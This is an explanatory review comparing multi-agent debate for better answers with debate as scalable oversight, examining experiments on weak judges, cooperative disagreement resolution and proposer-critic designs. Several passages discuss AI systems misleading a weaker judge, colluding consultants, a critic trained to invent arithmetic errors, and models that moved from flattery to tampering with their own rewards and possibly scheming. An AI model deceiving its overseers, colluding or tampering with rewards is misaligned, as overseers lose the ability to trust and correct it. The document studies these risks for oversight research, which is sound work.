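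Shu replaced each of the seven votes in turn for all 291 programs, a total of 2,037 replacements. Before debate, eight replacements changed the verdict, all for the better. These came from just two programs, where replacing any of the four majority votes changed the verdict. After one, two or three rounds of debate, no replacement changed a verdict. The check therefore improved accuracy by an average of only 0.39 percentage points before debate and by zero afterwards.

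A check that can overrule the panel even when the vote isn't close needs some other way to identify suspect verdicts. Shu let the test result overrule the agents only when their vote was close. Before the debate, every change made under this rule was a correction, and accuracy rose by 0.69 points. After the debate, the rule never applied. When the test result could instead overrule any verdict after the debate, only one change in three was a correction, and accuracy fell by 0.34 points.

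A similar problem arose when He and colleagues had a model read the full debate and decide whether to overturn the majority. According to Shu's summary, only 42.7% of its changes were right, and accuracy fell by 1.37 points. A more cautious system, trained for this task, was right 81.2% of the time.

It would be sensible to check close first votes before any discussion, along with cases where an agent fails to give a readable answer, since those tend to be contested too. Some unanimous first votes also need checking, because a third of the majority's errors in Shu's 291 programs were unanimous before the debate began, and looking for dissent would not have revealed them. The check should also fail in different ways from the agents. Another language model may make the same mistake as the others. Running a program can miss a bug that the tests don't cover, but the result doesn't depend on whether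 the code looks right.

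## Whether oversight should use cooperative discussion

In standard debate for oversight, a debater must keep defending its answer even after seeing that the opponent is right. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) consider this a flaw in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*. A model rewarded for persuading the judge has a reason to be persuasive rather than honest, and a weak judge may not notice the difference. They propose that the models settle their disagreement themselves and the judge check the result.

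The idea comes from human mediation, where a mediator helps two parties find out what they disagree about instead of ruling for one of them. Jiang and colleagues use "crux" to mean the disputed premise or step that a disagreement depends on. Their protocol borrows its procedure from debate for accuracy, since the models may revise their answers, but it shares the purpose of debate for oversight, since a weaker judge makes the final decision.

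### How two models settle a disagreement

Two models, called consultants, first answer a multiple-choice question independently. If their answers differ, each consultant reads the other's answer and reasoning and lists every point on which they disagree. For each point, it states which argument is stronger, or that neither is convincing. It then keeps its answer or adopts the other's, restates its reasoning in a few steps, and reports low, medium or high confidence. The discussion ends when the answers match, or after five turns. The judge then reads both final positions, with a note on whether the consultants agree, and gives a verdict. It may reject an answer even if both consultants agree on it.

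In one of the paper's examples, the consultants have to make 24 from the numbers 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each exactly once, and say which of five intermediate results they need. The solution is (3 + 3/7) × 7, so the right choice is 3/7. Claude Sonnet 4 finds it. GPT-4o chooses 6, although its own expression, 3 × 7 + 3, leaves out a 7 and doesn't involve a 6.

In the first turn, each consultant reads the other's reasoning and adopts the other's answer. In the second turn they swap back. In the third, GPT-4o adopts 3/7 again while Claude stays with it, and the judge accepts their shared answer. Claude also points out in this turn that GPT-4o's sum uses only three of the four numbers, which is the crux of the dispute, but GPT-4o changed its answer before reading this. If Claude alone had switched in the first turn, the discussion would have ended with both consultants choosing 6.

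Standard debate solved the same puzzle as its supporters would hope. GPT-4o had to keep defending 6, Claude kept pointing out that GPT-4o had no complete equation, and the judge ruled for 3/7 after counting the numbers in GPT-4o's sum.

### Better than debate, and better than a coin toss

Jiang and colleagues took their questions from GPQA, SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, three sets of expert-level exam questions. They kept only the 620 cases in which exactly one of the two consultants was right at the start. The judges were two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B.

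| Method | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 (%) | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2 | 19.9 | 19.6 |
| Standard debate | 52.2 | 46.3 | 49.2 |
| Judge reads two independent cases | 59.3 | 54.6 | 57.0 |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5 | 67.6 | 62.1 |
| Stronger consultant's first answer | 64.4 | 64.9 | 64.6 |

Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of 12 combinations of judge, question set and consultants. In eight of those 10, its lead was too large to attribute to chance.

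One of the two answers was always right, so guessing between them would have scored 50%. Debate did no better, at 49.2%, while disagreement resolution did 12 points better. The unaided judge's 19.6% is a poor baseline because that judge had to choose among all the options without knowing which two were in dispute. Telling it the two answers would have been enough for it to reach 50% by guessing.

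More than half of the 12-point gain does not require discussion. A judge who read a separate case from each consultant scored 57.0%, and with GPT-4o and Claude this method worked better than disagreement resolution. Simply trusting the stronger consultant would have scored 64.6%.

The debates were also unusually weak. On Humanity's Last Exam, the judges were right only 33% to 44% of the time, worse than tossing a coin. The judges may have been persuaded by bad arguments or picked an option that neither debater defended. The debaters had no training in debate and wrote only one draft of each argument, whereas Khan and colleagues chose the most persuasive of 16 drafts.

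A supplementary test supports cooperation more strongly. Jiang and colleagues sampled the questions again so that each consultant started out right about half the time, and always trusting the same one would score only about 50%. Disagreement resolution won 11 of the 12 comparisons and averaged 58.8%, against 42.4% for debate, so the consultants tended to move towards the truth. Other consultants' arguments may not be the whole reason. No comparison let a consultant reconsider its answer alone, and in Shu's experiment reconsidering alone accounted for most of the new agreement. On Humanity's Last Exam, however, GPT-4o and Claude scored only 34% to 36%, so there the discussion led them away from the truth.

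The benefit depended on how strong the judge was. With GPT-4o and Claude as consultants, the researchers added GPT-4 as a third judge and ranked all three on each question set by their unaided scores. Disagreement resolution was 6.3 points better than debate for the weakest judges, but 3.7 and 2.8 points worse for the two stronger groups. The ranking is fragile, because the two small judges' unaided scores on GPQA differed by only two questions out of 126.

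### When agreement helps the judge

A discussion can end with both consultants holding the right answer, both holding the wrong one, or the two still divided. Let *T*, *E* and *D* be the probabilities of these outcomes, and *q* the probability that the judge picks the right side when they are divided. If the judge accepts every agreement, its accuracy is

*T* + *qD*.

The full formula in the paper also allows for a judge that occasionally rejects an agreed answer or picks one that neither consultant gave.

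Suppose the consultants agree on the truth in 50% of cases, agree on an error in 20% and stay divided in 30%. A judge who accepts their agreed answers and guesses in the divided cases is right in 50 + 15 = 65% of all cases. If the consultants instead agree on the truth in 20% of cases and on an error in 50%, the judge's accuracy falls to 20 + 15 = 35%. The judge would then do better to ignore the discussion and choose between the original answers at random.

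The formula also shows when cooperation beats debate. In a debate the consultants always stay divided, so the judge's accuracy is *q*. If *q* is the same in both protocols, disagreement resolution is better when *T* + *qD* > *q*, which simplifies to

*T* / (*T* + *E*) > *q*.

Cooperation therefore helps only if agreements are right more often than the judge would be after hearing a debate. In the first example, 50 of every 70 agreements are right (71%). A judge who picks the right side in 80% of debates would score 50 + 24 = 74% with disagreement resolution, so cooperation would make that judge worse. This could explain why the stronger judges in the experiment did better with debate.

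The judge's contribution is less clear. The protocol is meant to make the judge a verifier, but GPT-4o-mini accepted 605 of the 607 answers on which the consultants agreed, and more than a third of the answers it accepted were wrong. Only 12 discussions ended without agreement, so removing the judge would hardly have changed the results. The experiment is therefore better evidence about debate as a way to improve accuracy than about debate as oversight.

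### What the theorem requires

The paper's main theorem is that sufficiently weak judges do at least as well with disagreement resolution as with debate, provided that the judges accept agreements and the consultants are reasonably well calibrated. A calibrated consultant's confidence matches how often it is right. The measure of calibration is the Brier score *β*, the average squared difference between a consultant's confidence and the outcome, which is 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

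The reasoning is easiest to follow for a consultant that is at least 50% confident in whatever answer it holds. When it is wrong, the gap is at least ½ and its square at least ¼, so it can be wrong in at most a share 4*β* of cases. The chance that at least one of two such consultants is wrong is at most 8*β*. They therefore agree on the truth with a probability of at least

1 − 8*β*.

This guarantee is better than chance only if *β* is below 1/16, and the experiments could not have produced such a low score. Jiang and colleagues counted high confidence as 75%, medium as 50% and low as 25%. Even a consultant that was always right and always highly confident would score (1 − 0.75)², which is exactly 1/16. The four consultants averaged between 0.24 and 0.27 over all their moves, about what they would have scored by always reporting 50%.

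The formal proof has a more basic gap because it compares a consultant's choice with the consultant's own belief about which answer is true. A consultant that is certain of the wrong answer and chooses it gets a perfect score of 0. A low score therefore shows that a consultant acts on its beliefs, but not that those beliefs are right. The case for cooperation thus depends on the experiments rather than the theorem.

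The consultants' behaviour also gives reason for caution. GPT-4o changed its answer in 86% of its moves, so its discussions with Claude mostly ended on Claude's final answer. GLM-4.6's scores imply that it reported high confidence nearly every time, whether it was right or wrong, so a judge couldn't use its reported confidence to spot a mistaken agreement.

### Cooperation without a required consensus

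Two other designs are cooperative but don't require the models to agree. In *ChatEval* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a panel of models discussed answers that other models had written. Each panel member had a different role, and the panel's verdict was a majority vote or, for numerical ratings, an average.

The main test used 80 open-ended questions, each with one answer from ChatGPT and one from a smaller model, Vicuna-13B. The panel chose the better answer or called a tie, and the researchers compared its verdicts with the majority view of three people. A single ChatGPT evaluator agreed with the majority on 53.8% of questions and a ChatGPT panel on 60.0%, a gain of five questions. With GPT-4, the figures were 61.3% and 63.8%, a gain of two questions. When every ChatGPT evaluator had the same role, the panel did no better than one evaluator, and further turns of discussion didn't help.

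ChatEval resembles oversight because it produces a verdict on another model's work. Motger and colleagues nevertheless count it as multi-agent debate. That label fits because the evaluators share a goal, none of them defends either answer, and they are not weaker than the models they assess. ChatEval is debate for accuracy, applied to the question of which answer is better. A final vote preserves some of the disagreement that panels tend to lose when they seek consensus. The design assumes that the evaluators are honest, but the models under evaluation need not be, since they take no part in the discussion.

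Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) argue in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* that competing debaters mislead the judge to win, while debaters who seek consensus drop disagreements that the judge ought to hear about. In their collaborative version of debate, each model adds evidence the other has missed, concedes the other's correct points, supports its claims with quotations that a program checks, and looks for weaknesses in its own case. The judge reads the whole exchange.

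The models had to detect errors in responses by GPT-4. With GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-70B as debaters and GPT-4o-mini as judge, the collaborative version scored 83.5%, the consensus-seeking version 82.1% and the competitive version 62.1%. GPT-4o-mini alone scored 81.0%. The measure, F2, gives more weight to finding every error than to avoiding false alarms. If 60% of the responses contained errors, a judge that flagged all of them would score 88%. The competitive version therefore scored lower mainly because its judge missed errors, and a measure that penalised false alarms more heavily would probably show a smaller gap. Because GPT-4o-mini was both a debater and the judge, the experiment did not test weak supervision.

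Chen, Niu and colleagues also offer a proof that collaboration is at least as good as competition. They point out that competing debaters may reach an equilibrium in which their messages give the judge no information. But they compare the worst equilibrium of competition with the best one of collaboration, and they assume that collaborators want to inform the judge, so much of the result follows from these choices. They suggest training models to inform the judge by rewarding messages that carry information about the correct answer. Giving that reward requires knowing the correct answer, which nobody may know in the cases where oversight is needed.

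### Whether the participants are honest

Jiang and colleagues state that they assume consultants generally follow instructions and reason reliably. Defenders of adversarial debate reject this starting point because a supervisor needs a method that still works when a model is trying to mislead.

In the original debate proposal, Irving and colleagues concede that forbidding debaters to change their position is unnatural, since both sides learn from each other in a human discussion. But the zero-sum reward gives each debater a reason to expose the other's flaws, which a consultant in a cooperative discussion lacks. The consultant loses nothing by conceding, and may even gain if developers reward agreement.

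Jiang and colleagues reply that a fundamentally dishonest model would make both protocols "similarly vulnerable". This is fair if both participants are dishonest and collude, since collusion would undermine debate too.

The reply is weaker if only one participant is dishonest. In a debate, an honest opponent has to keep objecting until the end, so the dishonest debater must fool the judge despite those objections. In disagreement resolution, the dishonest consultant can persuade the honest one first. The judge then hears no objection, and the judge in this experiment almost never rejected an agreed answer. Jiang and colleagues also call their protocol "structurally safer", arguing that following the truth is the most efficient way to resolve a disagreement, but this is true only of consultants who want to resolve it honestly.

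Research on misleading participants supports this concern in general terms. In *When Truth Is Distributed*, Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026) found that cooperative groups that usually worked out the truth seldom did so when one member with key evidence lied. The honest members repeated the false account, and it kept spreading after the liar left. However, these groups were more vulnerable to a lie than Jiang and colleagues' consultants, because each member had seen only part of the events and couldn't check the lie against a shared text.

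Supporters of cooperation can answer that debate itself creates dishonesty. When two models disagree and one is right, the rules force the other to keep defending an error, even if it would otherwise concede. Training can make this worse. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues instructed both the solver and its critic to mislead a deliberately weakened judge. The critic invented arithmetic errors, the judge believed they were real, and training didn't correct the habit. Even so, the solver's peak accuracy was about the same as in debates without instructions to mislead. In preliminary runs that allowed draws, debate training was no better than training without a critic, which hints that the benefit depends on one side having to lose.

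As a compromise between the two positions, a critic could be free to agree with the proposer but still report separately to the judge, as in Elasky and colleagues' proposer-critic debates.

### An experiment that could decide the matter

Jiang and colleagues tested existing models without training them, so their consultants had no practice in exploiting the protocol. The closest test made one consultant more persuasive or more eager for agreement. With these changes, the number of correct verdicts on 126 GPQA questions ranged from 84 to 90, compared with 85 without them. None of these consultants aimed to get a wrong answer approved. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained their models, but only in adversarial debate.

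A decisive experiment would use the same weak judge and the same questions under both protocols, with consultants trained to win approval for wrong answers. The researchers would know the correct answers but hide them from the judge. They should train the misleading consultant separately for each protocol, since tricks that work on a judge may not work on another consultant. One condition should pair it with an honest consultant and a second with another misleading one, to separate deception by one model from collusion. A third condition with two honest consultants would show how much opposition hurts the judge's accuracy when neither consultant is trying to deceive.

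Both protocols should have the same token budget, and the judge should see the same amount of each exchange. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, the judge read a full debate but only the final positions from a cooperative discussion. The questions should also include some that both consultants get wrong at first, because real supervisors can't remove those in advance. The main result would be how often the judge approves a wrong answer, compared with how often it does so after reading two independent cases.

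The experiment would be worth repeating with people as judges, because Jiang and colleagues used only models, and people gained more reliably from debate than models did in Carro and colleagues' experiment. A person might also be less likely than GPT-4o-mini to approve whatever two consultants agree on.

If disagreement resolution were still more accurate than debate with misleading consultants, the assumption of honesty would matter little in practice. If it were less accurate, the choice would depend on how often models mislead. Suppose disagreement resolution makes the judge 13 points more accurate than debate does when consultants are honest, roughly the lead that Jiang and colleagues found, and 39 points less accurate when they mislead. Debate would then be more accurate on average if more than a quarter of cases, 13/(13 + 39), involved a misleading consultant. A supervisor who feared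 one disastrous approval more than many small errors would switch to debate well below that rate.

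## Why the two are confused and what goes wrong as a result

Researchers who run debates usually know which kind they are studying. Most of the confusion arises when other people summarize the work in a sentence or two.

### How citations blurred the difference

When Du and colleagues introduced debate for accuracy in 2023, they called the 2018 safety proposal "most similar to our work", then said it differed in having people assess the debate and determine safety. The phrase suggests a closer link than they meant, since they use it again in the next paragraph for papers on combining different kinds of models. In their introduction, they name another inspiration, Marvin Minsky's book *The Society of Mind*, which explains intelligence as the joint work of many simple parts.

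Later summaries often mention what the two kinds of debate have in common but leave out how they differ. *Enhancing Serendipity Recommendation System by Constructing Dynamic User Knowledge Graphs* (Yong, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a recommender for the shopping app Dewu in which several copies of a model debate what a user might like. Its account of earlier research repeats Du and colleagues' sentence about the 2018 safety proposal almost word for word but omits the sentence that follows. It then credits "these approaches" with improving reasoning and factuality, which was Du and colleagues' aim but not that of the 2018 proposal.

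Other writers take the resemblance to mean that debate for better answers grew out of debate as oversight. *Arguing for the truth*, a post on the forum LessWrong, introduces the 2018 proposal and then describes Du and colleagues as "building on this foundation". Shu writes that debate among agents has "roots in the safety-via-debate program". According to *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025), multi-agent debate began as a method of oversight, and "another form", which some researchers call deliberation, appeared more recently. The 2018 proposal did come first, but Du and colleagues present it as related work, not as their starting point.

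The two are also confused in the other direction. Khan and colleagues, who study oversight, list Du and colleagues among four earlier projects that used language models as debaters. They describe the other three projects but not this one, so a reader could assume that it had the same purpose. Sakai, Song and Larson (2026), in *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, a paper on combining many answers from one model, place Khan and colleagues in the accuracy literature, citing them as showing that debate can bring out factual errors that a single model would pass on. But Khan and colleagues tested whether a judge who had not read a story could choose between two answers, and they introduced the error in each debate themselves by assigning it to a debater.

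Motger and colleagues include the 2024 oversight study by Kenton and colleagues in their review of 141 papers, but they cite neither Khan and colleagues nor the 2018 proposal. Their selection rules partly explain which papers they included. They first searched for papers that used the term "multi-agent debate" or its acronym, then followed citations from those. They excluded debates with human participants and debates on tasks such as image recognition, which would have ruled out the 2018 experiment with handwritten digits. Kenton and colleagues used only models, so their study qualified, but the review does not label it as different from methods for improving answers.

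### Why the mistake is easy to make

In ordinary use, "debate" can mean a shared discussion, as in a seminar, or a contest between opposing sides before a judge, as in a trial. Motger and colleagues start from a dictionary definition, "serious discussion of a subject in which many people take part". That fits agents who pool their ideas, but it leaves out the opposing sides and the judge that oversight usually needs. Chen, Niu and colleagues use the acronym MAD, for multi-agent debate, for both kinds, so readers can infer little from the acronym about how the models will behave. They distinguish the two by the participants' goals. In the competitive kind, each debater tries to convince the judge of its assigned answer. In the consensus-seeking kind, both participants gain when their answers match.

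"Judge" is ambiguous too. In debate for oversight, the judge does not take part in the debate. Shu uses the word for seven models that assess programs, then debate by reading one another's verdicts and revising their own.

The transcripts can also look alike. In the treasure-chest problem, the objection that someone has subtracted 35 twice could appear in either kind of debate. An agent working toward a better answer should then correct its total, while a debater in an oversight debate has to keep defending it. But concessions don't reliably show which kind of debate a transcript comes from. Liang and colleagues' debaters oppose each other in front of a judge to find a better answer, while Elasky and colleagues' critic may agree with the proposer even though the verdict is meant for supervision.

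The presence of a judge settles little, as the survey's counts show. Among the 151 designs that Motger and colleagues found in their 141 papers, a judge had the final say in 39.1% and the agents decided together in 52.3%. For 97 designs, they could also classify the method of reaching the final answer:

| How the debate ends | Designs | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 45 | 46.4 |
| Consensus | 20 | 20.6 |
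| A judge evaluates the arguments | 13 | 13.4 |
| Scoring | 10 | 10.3 |
| Weighted vote | 5 | 5.2 |
| Average of numerical answers | 4 | 4.1 |

Two thirds of these designs end in a majority vote or a consensus, as one would expect in a literature about accuracy. The 13 in which a judge evaluates the arguments look more like oversight, but most of the examples Motger and colleagues give are ordinary tasks, such as comparing scientific papers or finding flaws in software. Their classification has no entry for whether the judge is weaker than the debaters or for what the participants gain by winning, the two facts that would best identify a case of oversight.

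Shared test questions add to the confusion. Du and colleagues use MMLU and the grade-school maths problems of GSM8K, as do Kenton and colleagues. On MMLU, Du and colleagues' agents choose among four answers, while Kenton and colleagues' judge chooses between the correct answer and one randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 71% is therefore 46 percentage points better than guessing in the first study and 21 points better in the second.

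The most misleading overlap is the word "accuracy", which both literatures use for their main result. Suppose a strong model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, while a weaker judge gets 60 right alone and 75 after reading a debate between two copies of the strong model. A results table might report this as "debate: 75%". A reader who takes that for the accuracy of the group will think debate lowered the strong model's score by 15 points, when it raised the judge's score from 60 to 75. This usage dates back to the 2018 proposal for debate as oversight, whose abstract reports a rise in "accuracy", meaning the accuracy of the digit classifier that served as the judge.

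Even the software invites confusion. Du and colleagues' project page and Khan and colleagues' code repository share the name "llm_debate".

### Researchers who keep them apart

Several researchers explicitly distinguish the two. Kenton and colleagues list uses of debate in translation, mathematics and text assessment, then explain that they study it for oversight "rather than as a self-improvement, or inference-time improvement technique". They add that the important experimental result is therefore the accuracy of a weak judge, not of one as strong as the debaters.

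Elasky and colleagues distinguish the two kinds of debate by procedure. They study "judge-mediated debate" and contrast it with methods that use group discussion and majority voting, whose "debate" they put in quotation marks. Procedure is an imperfect guide, however, because their examples of the second group include Liang and colleagues' method, which has a judge. Qian instead distinguishes the two by purpose, writing that debate has "two related but distinct purposes", oversight and the generation of answers. This correctly classifies Liang and colleagues' method as answer generation, because its judge helps to produce an answer.

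A writer who knows the distinction can still fail to apply it. In the introduction to the same paper, Qian cites Kenton and colleagues as evidence that debate doesn't consistently beat a well-prompted single model or a vote. But none of Kenton and colleagues' six procedures was a vote, and their single-model baseline was the judge answering alone, which was often weaker than the debaters. Qian describes their result correctly in the later section on related work.

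### Better answers don't show that a system is safe

Debate can make AI safer in one sense when it helps agents answer more accurately, because a wrong diagnosis or an overlooked security flaw does harm. Motger and colleagues found that researchers in medicine, software and security use debate mainly to reduce errors or make systems more trustworthy.

Oversight has to deal with models that mislead their supervisor or have learned to please rather than inform, whereas debate for accuracy assumes the agents are honest. If copies of a model share a habit of writing what raters like, this kind of debate gives them no incentive to criticise that habit in one another. Higher scores on maths problems can't show whether debate would expose the habit.

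A more accurate judge is better evidence, but it doesn't establish safety either. Khan and colleagues point out that their debaters had been trained on human preferences, which tends to make models honest, so it is unclear whether the method would work on deceptive ones. Elasky and colleagues say they tested only whether debate gives a weak judge more accurate labels, which is one requirement of a safety case. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues did train models through debate, but they leave it to future work to connect that training with less deception, sycophancy or scheming (performing well in training to gain power later).

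Kenton and colleagues (2024) describe an experiment in which models that had learned simple ways of exploiting a faulty training signal, such as flattery, went on to tamper with their own rewards. More capable models might go from there to scheming. If so, better verdicts during training would make scheming less likely. Kenton and colleagues present this last step as a hypothesis, and experiments on a judge's accuracy can't confirm it.

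### Losing to a vote doesn't refute oversight

Many comparisons find that a vote over independent answers does as well as debate with less computation. This is evidence against debate as a way to get better answers, but it is little evidence about oversight, because a vote helps only if the voters are more often right than wrong. Khan and colleagues' unaided model judge, which hadn't read the story, was right 48% of the time when choosing between two answers. If nine such judges voted independently, the majority would be right only 45% of the time, and voting would give them no information about the story.

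Instead of judging a debate, a supervisor could have the stronger models vote, which might well produce more accurate answers. But the supervisor would then no longer be checking those answers, and the vote would not reveal a fault that the models share. Kenton and colleagues mention the finding that debate is no better than voting at reasoning tasks before testing weaker judges. They had no need to rebut it, because it concerns whether debate improves models' answers, while they were testing whether debate helps a weaker judge oversee stronger models.

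The objection does hold when the judge is as capable as the debaters and sees the same material, because then nobody is supervising a stronger model. In a study of group discussion, Hao and colleagues found that agents respond more to how many peers hold an answer than to whether one of them is right. A model that weighs arguments this poorly in a group might also weigh them poorly as a judge. That needs to be tested on judges directly, as Elasky and colleagues did when they checked how often their judges worked through the problem for themselves.

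### A better judge doesn't mean better debaters

A judge can choose correctly more often after a debate even if the debaters have learned nothing. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, the debaters had already read the story, so only the judge learned anything about it from the debate. The judge still did worse than a model that could read the whole story. Someone who only wanted the right answer would have done better to ask that model directly.

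Training can also improve either the judge's accuracy or the model's answers without improving the other. In Arnesen and colleagues' experiment, the judge became more accurate although training could improve only the debaters' arguments, not their answers. In Wells and colleagues' experiment, the solver's answers got better while the judge got worse. Measuring both outcomes requires scoring the judge's verdicts and testing the trained model without a debate.

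A more modest version of the inference is often sound. When a judge improves, at least one debater probably had something useful that the judge lacked. This is true by design when only the debaters can read the story being debated. When everyone sees the same material, the judge may simply have benefited from having more text to think about. Debaters can also improve if the judge's verdicts are used as rewards, as in Kenton, Janzer and colleagues' training runs, but only a test on problems with known answers can show whether they have.

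### What carries over from studies of conformity and bias

*RAudit* (2026), which proposes a method for auditing a model's reasoning, contrasts the hope that opposition will reveal errors with a finding that multi-agent systems collapse to the majority opinion. The hope comes from the 2018 safety proposal, but the finding comes from groups of agents that can change their answers. A standard oversight debate has two debaters, so there is no majority to join. Neither may switch sides, and each loses if the other wins. The paper also presents its independent evaluator as a fundamental difference from earlier debate systems, although the 2018 proposal relies on an independent judge too.

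Conformity becomes a problem for oversight when these rules change. A critic that is allowed to agree with the proposer might do so just to be agreeable, and consultants who are supposed to resolve their differences can agree on a wrong answer. Conformity can also affect the judges. UK AISI and others have suggested using several judges, and Carro and colleagues, who tested such panels, note that earlier experiments had hardly examined the idea. If the judges discuss the case before they decide, they are holding a debate for accuracy about who won, so the findings about majorities apply to them too.

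Evidence about biased judges carries over more readily from one use of debate to the other, because a model that reads two arguments may have the same weaknesses whatever its verdict is for. Elasky and colleagues expect three known biases of model judges to matter in oversight: preferences for answers in a particular position in the text, for longer answers, and for the judge's own output. Khan and colleagues had to guard against the first two, so they ran each judgment twice with the debaters' order swapped and limited the number of words. The third matters less when both debaters are copies of one model, since a preference for that model's style helps neither side.

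The same bias has different consequences in the two uses. In a single debate for accuracy, a judge that favors long answers will get some questions wrong. If the same judge supplies rewards for thousands of training steps, the debaters will learn to write at length, as the critic did in Kenton, Janzer and colleagues' experiment before they capped its messages. An error rate measured on untrained models may therefore greatly underestimate the error rate in oversight. Conversely, findings about judges are not evidence about designs in which the agents vote or agree among themselves. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* warns that rhetoric may fool judges and that group dynamics may bias the group's output, but most systems are exposed mainly to one of these problems.

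### Five questions for reading a debate paper

The name of a method is a poor guide to what its results mean. The answers to these questions are a better one:

1. **Who decides?** If the agents vote or reach a consensus, the reported accuracy belongs to the group. If a judge decides, it may belong to the judge alone.
2. **Is the judge weaker than the debaters, and in what way?** A judge that lacks a document needs different help from one that can't follow the reasoning. If the judge is not weaker at all, the experiment says little about oversight.
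3. **What are the participants rewarded for?** An instruction to win is not the same as training to win. Only training gives a model thousands of chances to find the judge's weak points.
4. **May one of them mislead?** Results from participants who are all trying to be right don't show what happens when one isn't.
5. **What is the baseline, and what budget does it get?** A claim about better answers needs a vote with at least as many answers or tokens. A claim about oversight needs the judge's score without help.

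Here are the answers for three papers, the last of which is a mixed case:

| | Du and colleagues | Khan and colleagues | Shu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The agents, by converging on an answer | A person or model that hasn't read the story | Seven agents, by majority vote |
| Weaker judge | No judge | Yes, but only in information | No outside judge, though some agents are weaker than models whose programs they check |
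| Reward | None | None in training, but a model selects the most persuasive drafts | None |
| May one mislead | No | Yes, one debater always defends a wrong answer | No agent is meant to, but a faulty program may look correct |
| Baseline and budget | One agent, reflection and, on three tasks, a vote with half as many answers or fewer | The judge alone, and consultancy with the same word limit | The agents' first verdicts, and a second look without peers |

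Du and colleagues' results therefore bear on whether discussion improves answers, and even that comparison favors debate too much because the vote was small. Khan and colleagues show that opposed arguments can inform a judge who lacks the facts. They didn't test whether debate beats a vote among models that have read the story.

Shu's experiment is harder to classify. The task resembles oversight, since models must approve or reject programs written by other models. Models including Claude Opus and GPT-5 wrote the programs, and the reviewers include smaller models such as Claude Haiku and GPT-4o-mini. But the models that wrote the programs take no part in the discussion, so they cannot defend a bad program or explain a good one. The reviewers treat one another as peers and may change their verdicts at any time. Shu's finding that one exchange removes most of the dissent is a warning to anyone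 who wants a panel of models to approve code, but it is not evidence about whether a judge would spot more bugs by listening to two debaters, one of whom has to argue that the program is wrong.
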